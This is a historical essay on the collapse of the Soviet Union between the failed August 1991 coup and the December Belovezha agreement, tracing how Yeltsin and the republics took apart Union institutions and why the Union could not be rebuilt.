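On 23 August Gorbachev replaced the three caretakers he had chosen the day before to run the Defense Ministry, the Interior Ministry and the KGB. He and Yeltsin talked alone for an hour and a half that day, then met the leaders of the other republics taking part in the treaty talks. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force commander who had opposed the coup, became defense minister. Viktor Barannikov, Yeltsin's own interior minister, took over the Union's Interior Ministry. Vadim Bakatin, whom Gorbachev had dismissed as interior minister in December because hardliners found him too liberal, took over the KGB. Gorbachev presented these as joint decisions, but the quick reversal suggests pressure from Yeltsin, who announced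 Barannikov's appointment himself, at KGB headquarters. The pressure is least clear in the case of Bakatin, who had served Gorbachev before and had flown to Crimea to fetch him.

Gorbachev and Yeltsin agreed that if either could not act, his powers would pass automatically to the other. They meant this to protect against another coup, but it also made Yeltsin, the president of one republic, next in line for the Soviet president's powers.

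Gorbachev then went to the White House to thank the Russian deputies, with millions watching on television. According to the transcript in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Eltsin Humiliates Gorbachev* (1991), he told them which of his ministers had resisted the coup. Yeltsin had given him notes of the 19 August Cabinet meeting and now asked him to read them aloud. Gorbachev said he had not looked at them yet. He read them after deputies shouted at him to do so, according to the eyewitness report in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Is Elbowed Aside on Yeltsin's Turf* (1991). The notes covered about a dozen ministers, some enthusiastic about the coup and some evasive. Only Nikolai Vorontsov, the environment minister and the one Cabinet member outside the Party, had denounced it.

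Yeltsin next asked for something of more practical value, a decree from Gorbachev confirming the ones Yeltsin had issued during the coup. Gorbachev had already said that those decrees were legitimate in the circumstances. In the transcript, Gorbachev protests that they had not agreed to "give away everything right away." The newspaper's reporter heard him say they had not agreed to give out all their secrets, which fits better with Yeltsin's reply that this was no secret. According to the transcript, Gorbachev then told the deputies he had agreed to issue the decree. Yeltsin reminded him that one of Yeltsin's decrees, signed on 20 August, gave Russia all property on its territory except what served functions it had delegated to the Union. Gorbachev said he did not think he had walked into a trap, and asked for more precise wording.

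Yeltsin then held up another paper and said that, "on a lighter note," he would sign a decree suspending the Russian Communist Party (Newsday, 1991). Gorbachev kept repeating Yeltsin's name and patronymic, and Yeltsin signed the decree. When Gorbachev left, more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded his car for about half an hour.

On 24 August Gorbachev resigned as the Party's general secretary. The same day Yeltsin and his ministers took over the KGB's government telephone lines, the whole Union communications ministry, the archives of the Party and the KGB, and the Union's economic ministries. Yeltsin also recognized Estonia and Latvia as independent states, although if any government in Moscow had the authority to do so, it was the Union's.

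Ian Bond, in the Centre for European Reform's *The Moscow coup(s) of 1991*, calls this a second coup, and the one that mattered. Yeltsin had no constitutional right to take command of the economy or the Soviet security forces in Russia, and Muscovites did not protest when he did. The description fits his later decrees better than his earlier ones. On 19 and 20 August usurpers held the Union's ministries, and somebody had to tell officials whom to obey. By 24 August the usurpers were in jail and the lawful president was back in the Kremlin, so the emergency no longer explained why Russia needed the satellites and the archives. But Yeltsin used no force against Gorbachev, who had publicly approved the earlier decrees and did little to resist the later ones.

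### The Party

The leaders of the Party, the KGB, the army command, the Cabinet and the Union parliament had all joined the coup attempt or tolerated it. The Union governed through these bodies, so each investigation or purge also weakened Gorbachev.

Oleg Shenin, a member of the Party's ruling Politburo, had gone to Crimea with the ultimatum. Gorbachev named Yuri Prokofiev, the Moscow Party leader, as a supporter of the coup, and some local committees and newspapers had backed it. The case against the rest of the leadership was mostly that it had done nothing. In his resignation statement (*Gorbachev Resigns from the Communist Party*, 1991), Gorbachev complained that the Politburo and the Secretariat had not spoken out, and asked the Central Committee to dissolve itself. The Secretariat replied that it had known nothing in advance but, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), admitted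 that it had failed to wage an "organized struggle" against the plotters.

Gorbachev, Yeltsin and Moscow's city government acted against the Party without waiting for an investigation. On 23 August, while a crowd threatened to storm the Central Committee's headquarters, Gorbachev ordered the staff out, and police and city deputies sealed all 2,000 rooms. *Communist Party Under Siege* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) cites an official inside who said people had been shredding and burning files all day. The city government seized the Party's local offices. Yeltsin closed *Pravda* and five other Party newspapers, although *Pravda*'s staff registered it as an independent paper and planned to publish again on 31 August. On 25 August he nationalized the Party's property in Russia.

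The Union parliament suspended the Communist Party throughout the country on 29 August and froze its money. RFE/RL (1991) reported the vote as 283 to 29, with 52 abstentions, while Deseret News' *USSR Suspends All Activities of Communists* (1991) reported only nine votes against. The deputies rejected a ban, but Yeltsin imposed one in Russia on 6 November, on the ground that the Party had never been a party. His decree (Eltsin, *Communist Party Banned*, 1991) describes it as a "special mechanism" for exercising power by fusing with the state. Russia's Constitutional Court partly reversed the ban a year later.

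Yeltsin's description was partly true, which helps to explain why the loss mattered to the Union. Gordon Hahn (2015), in *Perestroika's Demise*, argues that the Party's apparatus of committees and departments held party and state together, so the fall of the regime in August brought down the state within months. Gorbachev had been dismantling that apparatus since 1988, and the Party could no longer simply give orders to Yeltsin or to Lithuania. But it still had cells in the army, the police and the KGB, and the leaders of several republics still sat in its Politburo. The presidents of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan resigned from the Politburo on 23 August. From then on, the Union had no organization that could discipline a republic's leader by threatening his career.

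### The KGB

Kryuchkov had led the plot, and much of the KGB's top management had worked on it. Prosecutors detained his first deputy, Viktor Grushko, and arrested Yuri Plekhanov, the head of the bodyguard service, whose men had helped isolate Gorbachev. On 28 August Gorbachev dissolved the agency's governing board and appointed five Soviet and five Russian legislators to investigate it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Ousts KGB's Ruling Body* reported.

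Bakatin then began transferring parts of the KGB to other bodies. About 230,000 troops went to the Defense Ministry, and the bodyguards went to the president's office. The communications staff, who took up about a quarter of the KGB's budget, went to a new state committee. In the Baltic republics, the local branches came under new control or closed. The head of the Estonian KGB first insisted that he answered to Moscow but later said that the republic controlled his agency.

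On 11 October the leaders of the republics, meeting with Gorbachev, voted to abolish what remained of the KGB. Deseret News' *Soviets Vote to Scrap KGB and Form 3 New Agencies* (1991) lists its replacements as a central intelligence service, a counterintelligence service shared among the republics, and a border committee. Gorbachev signed the decree on 24 October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Post-Soviet Developments*.

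When the KGB was broken up, the Union lost its means of watching and intimidating politicians in all fifteen republics. The National Security Archive (2021), a research group at George Washington University, says the break-up helped weaken the ties between the republics. But much of the organization survived. At the end of August the KGB still had an estimated 400,000 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reviled KGB Will Still Be in Cloak-and-Dagger Business* (1991). Gennady Titov, the head of counterintelligence, had been on vacation during the coup and kept his job. He told reporters he was not afraid of a purge. Even Bakatin said he would sooner resign than release the files on informers.

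In November Yeltsin turned the KGB's Russian branch into a Federal Security Agency that answered to him (news reprinted by Interfax, 2021). Gorbachev no longer had a security service that could act against Yeltsin. Bond thinks large parts of the old KGB carried on under new names with the same ethos.

### The army command

Yazov and Varennikov were under arrest. Moiseev lost his posts at the head of both the defense ministry and the general staff. Fedor Kuzmin, the commander in the Baltic, had threatened to arrest the chairman of Latvia's parliament, and Shaposhnikov had him replaced within days. RFE/RL (1991) reported that Shaposhnikov planned to replace 80 percent of the high command with younger men less likely to act against the constitution. Pavel Grachev, the paratroop commander, became first deputy minister and also took charge of Russia's committee on defense, so he served both Gorbachev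 and Yeltsin.

Gorbachev banned all party activity in the army, the police and the KGB on 24 August, two days after Yeltsin issued a similar order for forces in Russia. The ban ended the system of political officers through which the Party had supervised commanders.

The army, unlike the KGB, remained intact, but the Union could no longer use it at home. Soldiers had already failed to stop secession in Tbilisi and Vilnius, but until August the republics' leaders still had to consider that Moscow might try again. Then the defense minister, Shaposhnikov, ruled it out, promising on the radio that while he was minister the armed forces would "never in any circumstances" act against the people. In Vilnius the OMON, special police who had terrorized the city since January, left their barracks on 25 August. Their commander appealed to European governments for asylum for eighty of his men and said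 he was sorry only that the Soviet Union no longer existed, though it would last almost four more months.

### The Cabinet and the economy

The notes that Gorbachev read out on 23 August led to the Cabinet's removal. He dismissed his foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, for maneuvering during the coup, and said that the whole government had to go. On 24 August he assigned a committee under Ivan Silaev, the prime minister of Russia, to find a new government. Its other members were Yeltsin's economic adviser Grigory Yavlinsky, the industrialists' leader Arkady Volsky, and Moscow's deputy mayor, Yuri Luzhkov. The committee soon took over managing the economy itself.

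Silaev therefore headed both Russia's government and the body standing in for the Union government. On the day of his appointment, his Russian ministers decreed that they would control the Union's economic ministries until a new Cabinet was formed. They also took over the property and duties of two of the most important, the planning ministry and Gossnab, which allocated supplies to factories. On 26 August Silaev appointed Russian officials to the top Union posts, including one who replaced Viktor Gerashchenko at the State Bank.

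The other republics would not accept this. *Yeltsin rouses fears of a new dictator* (Lorimer, 1991) reports that on 27 August Nazarbaev, who before the coup had been due to become the Union's prime minister, attacked Russia's "great-power, chauvinist" attitude. The next day Volsky announced that Silaev had reversed the appointments. Gerashchenko got his bank back after three days, and the Russian sent to run the Finance Ministry had reportedly never turned up. Deputy ministers would fill in for their disgraced superiors.

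The retreat shows that Yeltsin could not take over the Union's offices and govern all fifteen republics from them. But the Cabinet did not return either, so the Union no longer had a government of its own that could plan production or propose a budget. The committee that replaced the Cabinet could do little without the republics' consent.

### The Union parliament

Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Supreme Soviet, was not a member of the Emergency Committee. But the general prosecutor told deputies that Lukyanov had attended the plotters' meeting the night before the announcement, had justified their plans with the constitution in his hands, and had promised that parliament would approve. On 29 August the deputies voted 360 to 2 to lift his immunity, and he faced a charge of high treason. The prosecutor then resigned because his first deputy had cooperated with the Committee.

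The Committee had called a session of deputies to approve its actions, but the session opened on 26 August and condemned the Committee. At least three members of Soyuz, the hardline group, still tried to justify the coup. The deputies decided that their whole membership needed renewing.

The deputies also took back the special powers they had given the presidency the year before. The motion failed at first because speakers pointed out that Gorbachev had rarely used the powers. It passed, 279 to 37, after others argued that the Emergency Committee had used them. The deputies were trying to make the presidency less dangerous if someone seized it, but they also took powers from Gorbachev, whom the plotters had detained.

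### The republics declare independence

Lithuania had declared independence in March 1990 and Georgia in April 1991. Ten more republics followed between 20 August and the end of September.

| Republic | Declaration in 1991 | Position on the New Union Treaty in July |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 20 August | refused |
| Latvia | 21 August | refused |
| Ukraine | 24 August, subject to a referendum | leaders in favor |
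| Byelorussia | 25 August | would sign |
| Moldova | 27 August | refused |
| Azerbaijan | 30 August | would sign |
| Kirghizia | 31 August | would sign |
| Uzbekistan | 31 August | would sign |
| Tajikistan | 9 September | would sign |
| Armenia | after a referendum on 21 September | undecided |

Estonia and Latvia declared independence while the coup was still going on and would have left anyway. More surprisingly, six of the nine republics that had negotiated the treaty declared independence within three weeks of the coup's collapse. Russia, Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan had not done so.

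Some of these declarations meant less than they appeared to. Byelorussia's parliament only gave constitutional force to its 1990 declaration of sovereignty. On 29 August, the leaders of all nine republics, including Ukraine, were still willing to sit on a new Security Council under Gorbachev. A declaration kept a republic's options open and strengthened its leader's bargaining position.

It could also protect a leader with an embarrassing record. The heads of Azerbaijan, Byelorussia and Tajikistan had sided with the Committee, and the last two lost their posts by the end of August. The National Security Archive argues that the Communist leaders of the republics wanted to keep their own centers of power and had to take the national cause from the dissidents who had started it. Almost all of them eventually led independent states.

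### Why Ukraine's Communists voted to leave

Ukraine was the second-largest republic, and Communists held the majority in its parliament. The chairman, Leonid Kravchuk, had stalled when Varennikov came to demand a state of emergency, but he had also refused to recall parliament until the coup had clearly failed. Bohdan Nahaylo writes in the Kyiv Post that Kravchuk then flew to Moscow and saw Gorbachev's humiliation.

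The session of 24 August lasted more than twelve hours, and Ukrainian television showed it live. At first the only item on the agenda was the situation after the coup and how to protect the republic's sovereignty from new threats. Parliament feared another coup enough to take jurisdiction over all military forces in Ukraine that day and vote to create a national guard. It is less clear why that fear would have moved the Communists, since some of them might have been content under the Committee.

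News from Moscow during the debate gave them a stronger reason. Yeltsin was putting his own people into key posts, and Russia's government was taking over the Union's ministries. A deputy, Valerii Batalov, asked what use Ukraine had for a union in which Russians held all the important positions. Kravchuk said such demands had distressed him too, warned of a wave of "drunken democracy," and then recommended independence. Independence offered some protection against an assertive Russia, which the National Security Archive says the republics' leaders feared whether Yeltsin ran it then or hardliners ran it later.

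It also protected the deputies themselves. Yeltsin had suspended the Party in Russia the day before and police had sealed its headquarters, so Ukraine's Communists could see what might happen to them. Their leader, Stanislav Hurenko, told them that failing to support independence would be a disaster. Ihor Yukhnovsky, one of the opposition's leaders, offered them an orderly transition, no recriminations against serving officials, and a referendum to confirm the result. The opposition also postponed the question of banning the Party. Nahaylo says the majority eagerly accepted the offer.

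The final vote was 346 in favor, with one against and three abstentions by Nahaylo's count. The Moscow Times' *Plokhy's The Last Empire Is the Best Account of the Soviet Collapse* gives two against and five abstentions. The historian reviewed there, Serhii Plokhy, emphasizes Kravchuk's opportunism, according to Times Higher Education's *The Last Empire*. The bargain over recriminations supports his view, as does the fact that former Party officials kept their seats and jobs even after the presidium of parliament gave in to public pressure and banned the Party on 30 August. But self-interest alone does not explain why they chose to leave the Union. In July, staying had been the safest course for a Ukrainian official, and Russia's behavior in the week after the coup made leaving safer.

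### Chechnya

In Checheno-Ingushetia, a small autonomous republic inside Russia, the coup brought down the local government. Its leader, Doku Zavgaev, was in Moscow on 19 August for the treaty signing and took no clear position. Most officials in Grozny, the capital, either favored the Committee or kept quiet.

The All-National Congress of the Chechen People, a nationalist movement led by a retired Soviet air force general, Dzhokhar Dudaev, had been demanding since May that the local parliament disband. On 19 August it denounced the Committee's members as criminals, called an indefinite strike and began to form armed units. The police arrested one of the Congress's leaders but released him the same day. Zavgaev returned on 21 August but could not regain control. The next day Dudaev's men seized the television station, and after he appealed for support on the air, people poured into Grozny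 from the villages.

Zavgaev might have stayed in power with help from Moscow, but Yeltsin's circle also wanted him gone. A delegation from the Russian government and parliament arrived on 26 August and warned him not to use force. On 3 September he declared a state of emergency, as the coup leaders had done, which probably did not help him because he was accused of sympathising with them. Dudaev's National Guard stormed a meeting of Zavgaev's deputies on 6 September. Khasbulatov, the acting head of Russia's parliament and himself a Chechen, welcomed Zavgaev's fall as a victory for democracy. On 15 September, with Khasbulatov present, the local parliament resigned and handed power to a provisional council.

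Yeltsin's allies had expected to replace Zavgaev with a Chechen leader of their own choosing. Instead Dudaev pushed the council aside, won an election in October and declared independence from Russia. Russia's government had helped to discredit the old authorities and now had no one in Grozny who would obey it.

A local leader's support for the coup was not enough to bring down his government. In Tatarstan, more than 30,000 people signed a demand for President Mintimer Shaimiev's resignation because he had allegedly backed the Committee. But his supporters held large rallies, and he stayed in office until 2010. Zavgaev, by contrast, faced an armed rival who also claimed the right to govern, and the government in Moscow refused to rescue him.

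### The interim bodies and the Baltic states

On 2 September, Gorbachev and the republics' leaders presented a joint plan to the Congress of People's Deputies, the large assembly that elected the Supreme Soviet. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets Toss Out Structures of Central State*, they admitted that the coup had blocked the treaty, and they proposed to replace the Union's institutions with temporary ones until they could agree on a new treaty and constitution. Sergei Alexeyev, the head of the Union's constitutional watchdog, told the Congress that the country was already "in a state of collapse," in a speech quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'The Only Decision, We Have No Other Way'* (1991).

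Gorbachev chaired the sessions forcefully, and on 5 September he got most of what he wanted. RFE/RL (1991) reported the result under the headline "Congress votes to abolish centralized power." A State Council of Gorbachev and the republics' leaders would take over executive power, and an inter-republican economic committee, again under Silaev, would coordinate the economy. The deputies also abolished the vice presidency, the office that had given the coup its legal cover.

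The republics' parliaments would send deputies to a new chamber of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet of the Republics. The text in Blätter's *Gesetz über die Organe der Staatsmacht und der Regierung der UdSSR* (1991) gives each republic twenty deputies and Russia 52, to make room for its autonomous republics, but each delegation only one vote. The Congress rejected a clause that would have ended its regular sessions, a decision RFE/RL reported under the headline "Congress saves itself," but it never met again while the Union existed.

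Under the old constitution, the republics had only the powers that the Union allowed them. After the coup failed, Gorbachev could do very little unless the republics' leaders agreed, and they could refuse to take part.

The Baltic states had not waited for the new arrangements. Lithuania took over its customs posts from midnight on 26 August and began issuing passports. By 29 August about thirty countries had recognized Latvia. That day Gorbachev was still complaining on Italian radio that the three Baltic states had ignored the Soviet constitution. The White House announced that the United States would act on its own if Gorbachev had not granted them independence by 2 September.

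The republics' leaders recognized Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as independent on 6 September, at the first meeting of the State Council. More than sixty countries had already done so, and Western ambassadors were moving in. Most people had expected the Congress to decide on Baltic independence, but a New York Times report, reposted as *Friday, September 6, 1991* (1991), says the leaders apparently kept it off the floor for fear of encouraging secession elsewhere.

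## September to December 1991: why the Union could not be rebuilt

In early September, Gorbachev and the leaders of ten republics presented the Congress with a plan for a Union of Sovereign States, in which each republic would decide how far to take part. Russia and Ukraine signed the plan. In December, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Byelorussia declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and nobody used force to stop them.

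Gorbachev was bargaining from a much weaker position than in the summer. Lukashin (2018), in *Drafting of the Union Treaty in September-December 1991*, reconstructs the autumn drafts from the State Council's records. The first draft, in mid-September, already left the Union no exclusive powers. On 28 September Yeltsin asked Gorbachev to delete the articles on a Union constitution and on Union taxes, which Yeltsin had accepted in July. He also asked that an assembly of legislators choose the president instead of the voters.

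### The economic agreement of October

Most of the republics' leaders were more willing to share a market than a government. In early October their representatives met in Alma-Ata, the capital of Kazakhstan, to prepare a treaty that would preserve tariff-free trade and keep the ruble as a common currency. Yavlinsky and Russia's economy minister led the work, and Ukraine's prime minister, Vitold Fokin, initialed the draft. Gorbachev canceled his trip because he wanted the republics to sign a political treaty first. In *Collapse* (2021), Vladislav Zubok calls this a miscalculation.

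According to the notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the State Council* (1991), Gorbachev told the republics' leaders on 4 November that an economic agreement would not start to work without a Union treaty. Islam Karimov, the president of Uzbekistan, told the same meeting that there could be no political agreement until the republics carried out the economic one. Both had a point, because a common currency needs somebody with the authority to decide how much money to print, but the republics had little reason to grant that authority while they were breaking their economic promises to each other.

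Yeltsin nearly stayed out of the economic union, but in October a call from Washington could still change Russia's position. By Zubok's account, Yeltsin told his aide Burbulis that he would not cooperate with Gorbachev. Only hours later, on 8 October, the American president, George H. W. Bush, telephoned Yeltsin and suggested that a voluntary economic union would make it easier to send aid and investment. Yeltsin said that Russia had the least to gain but would sign to save the Union.

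Ukraine was harder to persuade. At the State Council on 11 October, Kravchuk proposed discussing only the economic treaty and food supplies. According to the National Security Archive, he and Yeltsin also promised that day to sign a Union treaty. Zubok thinks they meant the economic treaty, and Lukashin reports that Kravchuk told the meeting Ukraine was withdrawing from the Union treaty talks until its referendum on 1 December. Zubok's and Lukashin's accounts fit better with the agenda Kravchuk proposed.

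Yeltsin wanted the republics to be free to introduce their own currencies, but Yavlinsky warned that the ruble zone would collapse if they printed their own money. The signing of the economic treaty, set for 15 October, fell through when Yeltsin demanded that each republic have a quota for printing rubles. Eight republics signed an amended version on 18 October, and Ukraine followed on 6 November. The signatories still had to negotiate the separate agreements on budgets, banking and trade needed to make the treaty work, which Yavlinsky thought would take two or three months.

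### Russia decides to reform alone

In September, Burbulis brought Yeltsin a secret memorandum urging Russia to become the Union's only legal heir and to reform its economy without the other republics. Burbulis may not have expected the separation to be permanent. He told one of Gorbachev's aides that Russia should distance itself from the other republics, recover, and then watch them gravitate back.

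On 28 October Yeltsin asked the Russian Congress for the power to free prices and rule by decree, and on 1 November the Congress granted it. He had not agreed the plan with the other republics, although they used the same currency. Shoppers heard only that prices would rise, and a week later Gorbachev told the State Council that Moscow's daily bread sales had jumped from 1,800 tons to 2,800.

Mikhail Bernstam, a Stanford economist, saw a more serious danger in a draft decree that Yegor Gaidar, the economist in charge of the reform, had asked him to read. The decree would have let anyone, including people from other republics, open a foreign-currency account in a Russian bank and change rubles into dollars. Bernstam expected people across the Union to bring their rubles to Russia. The other republics would then run out of cash for wages and borrow from the State Bank, which would have to print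 enormous sums, causing hyperinflation. Russia and its neighbors would put up checkpoints to stop money and goods from crossing, and armed clashes could break out along borders that had never been real ones, in a country with nuclear weapons scattered across it.

On 3 November Bernstam told Gaidar that Russia had three ways to avoid this. It could free its economy gradually, wait and act with the other republics, or leave the Union completely. He preferred either of the first two. Gaidar repeated the warning to Yeltsin by telephone that night, and the government softened the decree. It also put off freeing prices until January, but used the time to take over the Union's financial institutions.

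Whether to adopt Gaidar's economic program was probably the most important choice still open to Yeltsin after August. The failed coup had given him the popularity and freedom to act alone, but it did not require him to choose that program over a slower one, or over the joint reform that Yavlinsky was trying to negotiate.

### The November talks

On 2 November Gorbachev threatened to resign and leave Yeltsin to govern alone. Yeltsin promised to keep to what they had agreed. At the State Council two days later, Gorbachev admitted that they had failed to use their victory in August, and asked each leader to state his position on the Union. Yeltsin, who had arrived late, told him to keep to the agenda. None of the other leaders stated a position either. Fokin complained that half the mines in Ukraine's Donbass coalfield had stopped because Russia had not sent timber.

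The leaders of only seven republics (Russia, Byelorussia and the five of Central Asia) came to discuss the treaty on 14 November. After Gorbachev began packing his papers to leave, he and Yeltsin privately agreed on a "democratic confederate state." It would have a directly elected president and parliament but no constitution, and the republics would keep nearly all the money and power. The leaders told reporters there would be a Union, and planned to initial the text on 25 November.

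The draft left open who would be president of the new Union, and Gorbachev still hoped to win the post. Boris Pankin, the Soviet foreign minister, thought the Union would survive if Gorbachev and Yeltsin could trade jobs. No such trade was on offer, so Yeltsin would have handed authority back to an office that Gorbachev wanted to keep.

The Gorbachev Foundation's *Из стенограммы заседания Госсовета 25 ноября 1991* (1991) records that Yeltsin objected to the draft's wording at the meeting of 25 November. He wanted "a confederation of democratic states" instead of a confederate state, and said that Russia's parliament might not ratify the text otherwise. Stanislav Shushkevich, the head of Byelorussia's parliament, asked for ten more days. Karimov would not initial anything before his own parliament had seen it. Only the Kirghiz president and the vice president of Kazakhstan clearly supported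 Gorbachev. Gorbachev walked out, and Yeltsin and Shushkevich went upstairs to fetch him. The meeting sent the draft to the republics' parliaments without initials.

Later in the discussion Yeltsin gave what was probably his real reason, that there could be no Union without Ukraine. Galina Starovoitova, his adviser on nationalities, recalled that he asked her privately on 21 November how Ukraine would vote. She told him at least three-quarters of voters would choose independence. He could not believe it at first, but after forty minutes he said that Russia would recognize the result and that he would then meet the Ukrainian and Byelorussian leaders in Minsk. If she remembered the date correctly, he had already given up on the treaty when he argued over its wording four days later.

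### How Gorbachev ran out of money

Yeltsin had fought the Union over money before the coup. In December 1990 he cut Russia's contribution to the Union budget by 85 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Economy in Peril as Russia Slashes Funding* (1990). But the Union then had a Cabinet to bargain for it and controlled the bank and the printing presses.

On 15 November 1991, the day after he accepted the confederate state, Yeltsin signed the first of his reform decrees. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Takes Control Over Soviet Finances* reports that there were ten. They put the Soviet Finance Ministry, the mint and the gold reserves under Russia's Finance Ministry. They also stopped Russian payments to every Union agency that Yeltsin had not agreed to keep, such as the defense and foreign ministries. Russia normally supplied more than two-thirds of the Union budget. Another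 decree suspended oil shipments to the other republics from Russia, which pumped about 90 percent of the country's oil.

The other leaders objected, and Yeltsin left the Soviet Finance Ministry in place for the moment. On 22 November he took over all the State Bank's branches in Russia. Three days later the State Council voted to give the mint back to the State Bank, but Yeltsin ignored the vote. No Union body could make him comply, and the other republics depended on Russia for fuel and cash.

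Gorbachev asked the Supreme Soviet for 30 billion rubles to pay the central ministries. Since the September reorganization, its deputies had come from the republics' own parliaments, and the Russians among them could block him. They refused, and he had to borrow the money from Yeltsin. On 28 November, Gerashchenko said that the State Bank had 3 billion rubles left, enough for a day or two, according to Interfax. He asked for 90.5 billion in credit to cover the last quarter of the year. Gaidar said this would be a blank check for the other republics at Russia's expense, and parliament turned it down. Within hours, Gerashchenko halted all payments to the Union budget, including the army's.

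The three men met in the Kremlin on 30 November. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia to Bail Out Soviet Finances* reports that they agreed on a joint budget for Russia and the Union, and that Yeltsin guaranteed December's wages for state employees. He also promised that Russia would finance the military, science and culture. Gorbachev could now pay soldiers and officials only with Yeltsin's consent. He could not easily borrow abroad either, because Gaidar had announced that Russia would not honor new Union loans it had not approved.

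### The Ukrainian vote of 1 December

Ukrainians voted on whether to support the declaration of independence that parliament had passed in August. Turnout was 84 percent, and 90.3 percent of those who took part voted yes. The regional figures below come from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Ukrainian Independence Referendum*. The last column is turnout multiplied by the "yes" vote.

| Region | Turnout | "Yes" | "Yes" as a share of all registered voters |
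|---|---|---|---|
| Lviv (west) | 95.2% | 97.5% | 93% |
| Kyiv region (center) | 88.0% | 95.5% | 84% |
| Dnipropetrovsk (east) | 81.8% | 90.4% | 74% |
| Luhansk (east) | 80.7% | 83.9% | 68% |
| Donetsk (east) | 76.7% | 83.9% | 64% |
| Odessa (south) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 64% |
| Crimea | 67.5% | 54.2% | 37% |

The eastern coal and steel regions chose independence by a wide margin, even if one counts everyone who stayed at home as a no. In Crimea, a majority of those who voted said yes, but the yes votes came from little more than a third of the electorate.

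American observers concluded in the CSCE's *The December 1, 1991 Referendum/Presidential Election in Ukraine* (1992) that the vote was free and fair, with minor irregularities. The campaign was less balanced, since all the presidential candidates and the republic's television supported independence. Two-thirds of the Soviet soldiers stationed in Ukraine voted for independence. Kravchuk won the presidency on the same day with 61.6 percent.

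In March, 71.5 percent of Ukraine's voters had supported a renewed Union. Kravchuk's promises and Yeltsin's threats caused some of the later shift toward independence. Yeltsin's plan to free prices worried people in the south and east, and Kravchuk told them that Ukraine would remain stable and have cheap food. He told Crimea's parliament that the peninsula would have to pay about $3 billion a year for water from the Dnieper if it left Ukraine, and the parliament canceled a vote on joining Russia. A few days before the referendum on independence, Ukrainian-Americans leaked Bush's decision to recognize an independent Ukraine, which made independence look safer. Many voters later said they had not expected their vote to end the Soviet Union.

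Zubok thinks Gorbachev and Yeltsin could probably have steered Ukraine away from secession if they had worked together, but they hardly tried. Gorbachev appealed on television for Ukraine to stay, and Moscow newspapers and commentators mocked him. Yeltsin had stood beside Kravchuk on 4 November and said Crimea was Ukraine's own business. Given the referendum results in Donetsk and Luhansk, a joint campaign would more likely have reduced the majority for independence than reversed it. It might have had more effect by giving Kravchuk a reason to accept some loose association afterwards.

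On 30 November Yeltsin told Bush that if more than 70 percent of voters in Ukraine chose independence, Russia would recognize it at once. He said he did not want to be left in a union with the "five Islamic states" of Central Asia, which he thought Russia was feeding. He had also told the State Council that Ukraine could wreck a shared currency from outside by printing its own. These were serious reasons, but Ukraine's departure also suited him. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought Yeltsin was maneuvering to make Ukraine the immediate cause of a breakup that he himself wanted. A smaller union of the seven republics that had negotiated in November was still possible on 2 December, but Yeltsin did not want a union that Russia would mostly have to pay for and Gorbachev might lead.

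### Belovezha

Gorbachev telephoned Yeltsin on the evening of 3 December to propose a meeting with Kravchuk and Nazarbaev. Yeltsin said nothing would come of it and suggested an alliance of Russia, Ukraine, Byelorussia and Kazakhstan instead. On 7 December he told the parliament in Minsk that the three Slavic leaders would consider four or five versions of a union treaty. The three then met at a hunting lodge at Viskuli, in the Belovezha forest. Participants quoted by TribLive remembered Kravchuk as the decisive figure because he rejected any reworked Soviet Union. Aides drafted a different agreement overnight.

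On 8 December the three leaders, each with a senior colleague, signed an agreement creating the Commonwealth of Independent States. The Commonwealth had no president, parliament or citizens of its own. Its members promised to honor the Union's treaties, respect each other's borders and keep a single command over strategic forces and nuclear weapons. Any former Soviet republic could join.

The signatories of the 1991 agreement argued that Russia, Ukraine and Byelorussia had founded the Soviet Union in the treaty of 1922, and that the fourth founder, a Transcaucasian federation, had ceased to exist in 1936. This was a weak legal claim. If, as Lukashin says, the 1922 treaty had lost its legal force long before, it could hardly give its signatories special powers in 1991. The Soviet constitution allowed a republic to secede, but not three republics to abolish the state for the other nine. The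 1991 signatories partly avoided the problem by describing the end of the Union as a fact. In their declaration, summarized by Just Security (1991), they cited the deadlock over a new union treaty and the departure of other republics. Gorbachev called the agreement "illegal and dangerous," RFE/RL reports.

The parliaments could have refused to ratify the agreement. Lukashin gives the votes as 288 to 10 in Ukraine and 242 to 2 in Byelorussia on 10 December, and 188 to 6 in Russia two days later. Siegelbaum, in *The End of the Soviet Union*, thinks the leaders decided hastily, but very few deputies opposed them.

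### Why nobody used force

Gorbachev was still commander in chief. A month earlier, when Yeltsin declared a state of emergency in Chechnya, Gorbachev had shown that the post could matter by saying he would block any order that might start a war. But it was harder to make soldiers act, and he could not send Alpha Group without Yeltsin's agreement. The officials most willing to use troops had tried it in August and were in prison, and a new state of emergency would have looked like a second coup attempt. Gorbachev had also spent the autumn warning that a breakup could be bloodier than Yugoslavia's, so he had reason to fear starting the war himself.

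The army lost less at Belovezha than one might expect. On 4 November the Soviet defence minister, Shaposhnikov, had told the State Council that several republics were not sending conscripts, that unity of command was breaking down and that nobody should divide or "nationalize" the forces. The Belovezha agreement promised a united command, and Russia had just promised to pay for the army. Yeltsin called Shaposhnikov before anyone told Gorbachev. The White House's *Telcon with President Yeltsin of the Republic of Russia* (1991) records Yeltsin assuring Bush that Shaposhnikov fully supported the agreement. Yeltsin was not a reliable witness, since he also said that Nazarbaev was about to fly to Minsk to sign, when Nazarbaev had no such plan. But Shaposhnikov did nothing to oppose the agreement. The united command did not last long, as Kravchuk soon named himself commander of the Soviet forces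 in Ukraine.

Western governments had mostly wanted the Union to survive. At a White House meeting in September, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney argued that a voluntary breakup would serve American interests, and Secretary of State James Baker answered by pointing to Yugoslavia. Bush sided with Gorbachev but would not spend much to support him. When Gorbachev asked for $10 billion to $15 billion at a conference in Madrid at the end of October, Bush offered $1.5 billion, and Gorbachev turned it down. More aid might have given the republics a reason to stay, though much of it would have gone through a government that no longer controlled its own spending.

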